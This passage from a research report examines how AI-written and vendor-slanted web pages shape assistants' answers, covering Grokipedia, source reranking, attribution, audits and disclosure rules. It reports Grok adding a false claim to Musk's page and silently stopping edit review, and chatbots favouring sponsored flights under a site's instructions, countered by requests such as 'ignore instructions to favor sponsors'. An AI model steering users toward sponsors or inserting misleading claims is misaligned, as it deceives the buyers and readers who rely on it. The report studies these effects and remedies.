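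Assistants may also prefer AI-generated pages. Grossman and colleagues cite several tests in which AI retrieval systems, choosing from a limited set of documents, favored AI-generated ones. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* cites a related finding that models rate their own writing above that of other models even when people consider the two equally good. If a quarter of the available pages were AI-generated and an assistant was twice as likely to choose each of them as a human-written page, they would make up 40% of its sources. Nobody has measured such a preference in the assistants that people use, and it can't be determined from the audit, which did not record the pages that assistants passed over.

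### Grokipedia

Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI, is the clearest case of model output serving as a reference for other models. It opened in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles written by xAI's model Grok, and now has more than six million. Readers can suggest changes, which Grok approves or rejects.

PolitiFact compared Grokipedia's articles, which Grok writes, with Wikipedia's in November 2025. It found that where Grokipedia's wording departed from Wikipedia's, the new material lacked sources or made misleading or opinionated claims. Grok soon began to suggest most of the edits as well, more than three quarters of them in early 2026, according to Columbia Journalism Review. In January, it suggested adding to Musk's entry that the government's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein had never mentioned Musk, although the newest batch, published a day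 earlier, mentioned Musk several times. The model's owner had an interest in that claim, but the error doesn't show that anyone at xAI asked for it.

Grokipedia then stopped reviewing suggested edits. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, examined 34,519 pages with 225,496 suggested edits and found no decisions in the three months before August. They also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after April 24 and found no changes to the text. The SpaceX page still didn't mention the company's June sale of shares to the public, although several readers had suggested adding it. More than 13,000 suggestions were waiting for a decision. Before the reviews stopped, the median wait had been about three minutes, and Grok had accepted roughly three quarters of factual corrections.

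Other companies' assistants do use the site. In an analysis cited by DiResta and Robertson, the marketing-software company Ahrefs counted about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI answers, most of them from ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had about 25 million, or 70 times as many. Klonick and DiResta warn that a frozen encyclopedia can keep supplying such products with information that looks authoritative. This is plausible, but Ahrefs published its count in March, before the freeze, and no later count seems to exist. Grok began to check some articles and process suggestions again at the end of September, according to CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026).

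Grokipedia therefore confirms several steps of the loop outside the laboratory. A model wrote and edited the source, and other models' answers cited it. The case does not measure the gain. Estimating it would require finding claims that appear only in Grokipedia and counting how often other assistants repeat them, as researchers did with the invented concepts they planted online. Readers' corrections are one way for human knowledge to get back into machine-made text, but during the freeze xAI's system collected them for about five months without using them, a weakness that the formula leaves out.

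### The step nobody has observed

Assistants that people use today retrieve and cite pages that models wrote. How much those pages change the answers is less clear.

The open web, which developers crawl for training data, contains a great deal of AI text, so some of it almost certainly enters their corpora. Outsiders can't tell how much survives filtering at the leading companies. Laboratory experiments have shown rare content disappearing and a bias growing over several generations of models, but mostly in small models and often with little or no fresh human text. No study has followed a commercial slant, such as a preference for one backup vendor, through successive generations of a deployed assistant.

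*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* nevertheless states that biases "compound across generations". It is a commentary with no new experiment, and it relies partly on studies in which later models were more biased than earlier ones. A feedback loop could explain this trend, but so could differences between the models in size, data or post-training. The paper recommends that developers keep old models and give researchers access to copies from each stage of training, which would help to separate these causes.

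The commentary also describes how bias can pass through people, a part of the loop that retraining experiments leave out. People who have used a biased system may later write, rate or decide differently without it. In Glickman and Sharot's study, for example, users of a face-judging AI came to see more sadness in faces even before the AI had answered. The bias in human text, b₀, would then rise too, although it is constant in the formula. If a buyer chooses product A on an assistant's advice and later recommends it on a forum, a filter that removes machine-made text will keep the post because a human wrote it.

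## What reduces the bias at each step, and what it costs

Developers can give vendors' text less weight in training, search systems can rank it lower, and assistants can tell buyers that a vendor wrote it. Researchers have tested versions of these remedies, mostly on a small scale and seldom on product advice. Some reduce coverage or take more computing time, and many require someone to judge which sources to trust.

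### Changing the training data

Quality filters already remove much open marketing, though FineWeb-Edu removes an even larger share of user reviews. A developer could instead keep both and show the model independent text more often. In the earlier example of a corpus split equally between the two, 90% of marketing passages and 20% of independent ones called product A the most reliable. If the model saw every independent passage three times, the claim's probability would fall from 0.55 to

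(1 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.2) / 4 = 0.375.

Balancing the training data is harder when independent text is scarce. To balance fourteen pages about a vendor's test against one laboratory report, the developer would have to train the model on the report fourteen times as often as on each page, which would also multiply the effect of any mistake in the report. If commercial slant forms as early in pretraining as stereotypes do, the correction may also have to start early.

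Another option is to label each training document with its source. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that adding web addresses makes training more efficient. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with addresses on 60 billion tokens matched the test scores of a model trained without them on 100 billion. Labels for quality, or for broad topics and formats, made no difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) also found that only detailed labels speed up training, which may explain why specific topic labels, such as "Technology leader biography", worked about as well as web addresses in the first study.

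Adding addresses therefore seems worth the resources it requires. The first study offers the preliminary hypothesis that a model may learn to prioritize useful sources in this way. All three studies measured how efficiently models learn, and none shows whether the models become less biased.

A smaller experiment did test whether a model learns which source to trust. *Taken out of context* (2023) trained a model on descriptions of chatbots from two outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, which disagreed about each chatbot. Other descriptions in the training data named no outlet and agreed with TechNews 50% to 100% of the time, depending on the version of the experiment. When one outlet was more reliable, the model learned to give that outlet's answer. This fits the result of Krasheninnikov and colleagues, whose model learned from examples which of two tags to trust. A model could learn to distrust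 a vendor's address in the same way, but only if the corpus contained enough evidence against the vendor's claims.

A web address also identifies the website, but not necessarily the author. Much of the Chinese state's wording appeared on unrelated websites, and a reseller's address wouldn't show that the vendor had written the text.

### Tracing an answer to training documents

An auditor who finds that an assistant favors product A may want to know which training documents are responsible. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) calls this a fundamental open problem. The classical approach estimates how the answer would change if the model had never seen a particular document. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes this calculation as intractable for a large model and instead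 looks for training passages that resemble the answer. Berdoz and colleagues adjust the model slightly towards and away from the answer, and measure which training documents it then predicts better or worse.

Resemblance can mislead an auditor, because a page that quotes the forty-minute restore to criticize it may look as similar to the answer as the vendor's whitepaper does. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) trained nine open-weight models on a known set of documents and asked the models questions about those documents, some in deliberately disguised wording. They also added decoys that covered the right topic but lacked the fact needed for the answer. Their method ranked the right document in its top ten 52.2% of the time, compared with 37.3% for the best existing search method. An auditor would still miss the document almost half the time, even with all the candidates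 available.

Repetition also makes tracing harder. If fourteen pages make the same claim, removing any one of them may barely change the answer, although removing all fourteen would. The auditor would have to trace groups of related pages. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) proposes building models that show links to their training text as they make predictions, and suggests connecting them to systems such as OLMoTrace, which searches training data at web scale. Outsiders can't search the training data of existing commercial models because they don't have it.

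### Ranking pages by type of source

When a model answers from a web search, the pages it cites seem to depend more on the provider's search system than on the model. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) examined 761,495 citations from ten models, two from each of five providers. Company pages made up about 21% of the citations for every model. Differences between providers explained 96% of the variation in how often models cited unsuitable types of source, such as a personal blog for a medical question. A Perplexity model that reasoned before answering misrepresented its sources much less often than one that didn't (18.0% against 34.1%), but their rates of unsuitable sources differed by less than 2 percentage points. A better model may therefore represent its sources more accurately without finding more suitable ones.

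Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a simple change to the ranking. Their system scores each document d for a query q as

score(q, d) = sim(q, d) × λ(s)

where sim measures how closely the document matches the query, s is its type of source, and λ is a weight that the researchers chose by hand. Peer-reviewed research gets 0.95, government 0.90, established news 0.75, reports by organizations 0.70, blogs 0.50, user-generated content 0.40, unknown sources 0.35 and AI-generated text 0.30. The system takes the fifteen documents that match best, ranks them again with these weights, and keeps five.

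In a test with 120 health documents and ten queries, the share of relevant documents among the top five rose from 48% to 72%. The test included ten planted misleading documents, all labeled as user-generated or AI-generated. The average number of these in the top five fell only from 1.6 to 1.4, and it rose for two queries. Ten queries are too few to rule out chance, and someone could avoid the penalty by giving a misleading page a more respectable label.

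These weights were designed for health questions, but a shopping assistant that borrowed them could also rank a backup vendor's claims above complaints from its customers. The vendor's whitepaper would probably count as an organization's report, while a customer's complaint would count as user-generated content. A whitepaper with a similarity of 0.8 would then score 0.56, while even a complaint that matched perfectly would score only 0.40.

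### A vetted collection or the open web

An institution can avoid most weak sources by searching only documents that its editors have approved. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) measured the drawbacks of this approach at an Icelandic service that answers questions about the European Union, before a referendum on resuming membership talks. A Gemini model answered 287 questions twice, once from the service's archive and once from the open web, and five social science students with relevant knowledge reviewed most of the answers.

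| | Archive | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Addressed the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Had at least one source that a reviewer flagged | 6% | 35% |
| Publishable with minor edits, if it addressed the question | 87% | 72% |

The flag rates are not directly comparable, because reviewers could flag archive articles only as outdated, and web pages only as untrustworthy or irrelevant. The archive dated from 2011 to 2013, so a current archive would cover more. When the archive lacked the information, the model usually said so, which may be better than an answer from a partisan blog. The reviewers received about €10.45 per review, or roughly €5,800 for all 551 reviews. Web answers would need new checks as their sources changed.

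An easier measure had little effect. The researchers gave the model a list of trusted websites and told it to prefer them, which raised the share of citations to those sites from 12% to 21%. Sites missing from the list aren't necessarily unreliable, but the result shows that telling a model to prefer certain sources doesn't guarantee that it will use them.

### Naming interests and reporting disagreement

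An assistant that cites a source could also tell the reader who paid for it. DeBono and colleagues used research about cancer and three substances to test InfluenceMapper, a language-model tool that finds industry ties in medical papers. It reads each paper's funding and conflict-of-interest statements and lists each organization's ties to the study and its authors. People then decide which organizations belong to industry, because language models did poorly with vague names such as "Benzene Health Research Consortium".

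When the tool reported that industry had funded a study, it was right 100% of the time for benzene and cobalt and 98% for aspartame. For research grants to individual authors, the figures were only 83%, 59% and 54%, respectively. In the aspartame research, the tool identified 55 grants correctly and about 47 falsely. The evaluation did not measure how many ties the tool missed. The tool can find only ties that authors disclose, and a partner firm's blog post about a backup product may not disclose any.

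Even when a source clearly has an interest in a claim, a model may not discount the claim enough. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu et al., 2025) concludes that models have a basic sensitivity to people's motives but need improvement before they can apply it in new real-world settings.

Assistants could also report when their sources disagree. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) splits an answer into separate claims and checks each one against every retrieved document. Instructing models to be balanced made little difference. Without such instructions, 51.3% of the claims in reports by GPT-5.4 mini had documents both for and against them. With detailed instructions to hedge and attribute claims, the share was 50.2%, and for Qwen3 it rose from 53.9% to 55.8%. This may be partly because the measure can count "A reports X" and "B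 reports Y" as two one-sided claims.

Showing a model the specific conflicts in its own answer worked better. On a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, this raised the accuracy of four models by 1.0 to 4.1 percentage points over ordinary retrieval. Some of the gain came from a general instruction to weigh the evidence, and showing the conflicts added another 0.8 to 2.2 points. Checking every claim against every document took about ten seconds per item in one test.

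The method also treats all documents as equal. One of its scores is the share of relevant documents that contradict a claim. If fourteen pages call product A the most reliable and one laboratory disagrees, the score is 1/15, or about 0.07, so repetition makes the disagreement look minor. In one case, a model correctly answered that Singapore bans only the import and sale of chewing gum, but changed its answer because several documents stated that chewing gum is illegal there.

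An assistant can also ask about the buyer's budget and needs before recommending anything. In *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026), six models never named the brands Craftsman or L.L.Bean when asked only for brands in a product category. The brands appeared in some answers when the prompts described a consumer's needs and constraints, though the effect was limited. The models contained more information about the brands than their recommendations suggested. Monaco and colleagues also found that describing the buyer only slightly reduced the bias toward popular products.

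### Audits and disclosure rules

An auditor who repeats questions can detect a tilt too small for individual users to see. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks*, propose sending a fixed set of questions to several assistants every day for two weeks, then once a week, and recording the answers and citations. They estimate this would cost $50 to $300 if auditors use the companies' developer interfaces. But these interfaces can draw on different sources than the consumer websites do, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found for ChatGPT, so a cheap audit may miss what ordinary buyers see. Auditors should also vary the wording. In all 30 cases in a small test by Wen and colleagues, rewording a question changed which websites Gemini models cited.

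European law could make some audits compulsory. The EU's Digital Services Act requires search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks they create and to undergo independent audits. ChatGPT's search feature averaged 120.4 million such users in the six months to September 2025. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that the law should treat ChatGPT as both a search engine and a platform. Such audits would help the backup buyer only if they covered commercial slant as well as the better-known risks to elections and public health.

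The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. This duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until August 2027. In the European Commission's template, developers list the web domains that supplied the most text. The list could show that a developer used a reseller's website, but not whether a vendor wrote a given page or how much weight that page got in training.

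American consumer protection rules require companies to label paid advertisements, but a paid article can still reach an assistant as ordinary evidence. Wen and colleagues want assistants to label answers that rely on commercially connected sources, using clear signals such as affiliate links or the code that marks a link as sponsored. Critics reply that labels will sometimes be wrong and can make people distrust accurate information. Using only clear signals reduces such mistakes, but it lets vendors avoid the label by hiding their paid links, so the rule needs penalties for concealment. It would also miss most whitepapers, since vendors can publish them on their own websites without paying anyone.

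### Who decides which sources are reliable

Many of these remedies depend on someone's judgment of sources, and that person may also be biased. Einarsson and colleagues warn that an approved list concentrates editorial power in whoever maintains it. They question whether an AI company should have this role, and note that people disagree about what makes a source trustworthy.

Their evaluation shows how hard it is to separate reliability from politics. The only two cited outlets with nationalist-leaning audiences were among the alternative outlets that reviewers flagged. These outlets may have had lower standards, and a national survey also rated the heavily flagged outlets as less politically independent. But the reviewers were specialists in European affairs and, as the researchers acknowledge, could be seen as pro-EU. Rating a whole outlet can also be too crude. Reviewers flagged several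 pages on the news site Vísir as untrustworthy, but all were opinion pieces by members of the public, not its journalists.

Weights can also protect established names. A talented engineer who starts publishing backup tests on a blog would get 0.50 under Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon's scheme, less than a vendor's report, and might never get enough readers to be reclassified. The 0.90 weight for governments would favor state media, which could otherwise count as established news at 0.75. And if every assistant used the same list, they would all share its mistakes, so a buyer couldn't avoid them by asking a second assistant.

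Giving every page equal weight also favors some sources, because a vendor with fourteen pages then gets fourteen times the influence of a laboratory with one. In existing systems, quality filters and search rankings already favor some kinds of page. Developers chose these rules for other reasons, but the rules still affect whose claims reach buyers.

This reply shows that doing nothing isn't neutral, but it doesn't show that any particular set of weights is an improvement. For backup software, someone could test whether the favored sources predict which products restore data. No comparable test can settle whether Iceland should join the EU, so the case for a single official ranking is much weaker there. Einarsson and colleagues suggest showing readers where information came from, having an independent body label sources, or letting users choose which websites to search. They recommend measuring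 and disclosing the trustworthiness of sources, and leaving the choice of remedy to public debate. An assistant could solve part of the problem without rating publishers by counting fourteen pages about the same test as one piece of evidence. It would have to recognize their common origin, which is difficult when partner firms paraphrase.

### What a buyer can do

The best-tested measure for users is to give the assistant a clear rule for choosing. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated and extended *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, an earlier study in which a travel site's instructions encouraged a model to favor sponsored airlines. The model could recommend a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or a similar unsponsored one for $500 to $700. The researchers then added one of four short requests to the user's message. The table shows how often the models recommended the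 sponsored flight.

| User's added request | Ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore instructions to favor sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| Put all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

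The title mainly credits the table, but in the open-weight models the rule to pick the cheapest acceptable flight worked nearly as well on its own. The two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, are old. The bias also came from the site's instructions, and the model already had accurate prices for both flights. For backup products, the table might contain only figures that vendors chose to publish. A buyer could ask for a table of price, storage limits and independent restore results, with a blank where no independent result exists, but the experiment doesn't show how well this would work.

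Reminding users that an assistant can have a slant may also help. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested short warnings that AI can have "motives beyond just providing accurate information", which, according to its title, offered some protection. Warnings may be less effective in shopping, since the warning and labels in Salvi and colleagues' bookshop did not clearly reduce sales of the promoted books.

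A buyer who finds a suspiciously precise number can ask for a statistical review of the claim in a separate conversation. This worked in Pradhan and Goley's experiments, even with models whose estimates were influenced by such numbers. But the review can't recover the slower restores that a vendor left out.
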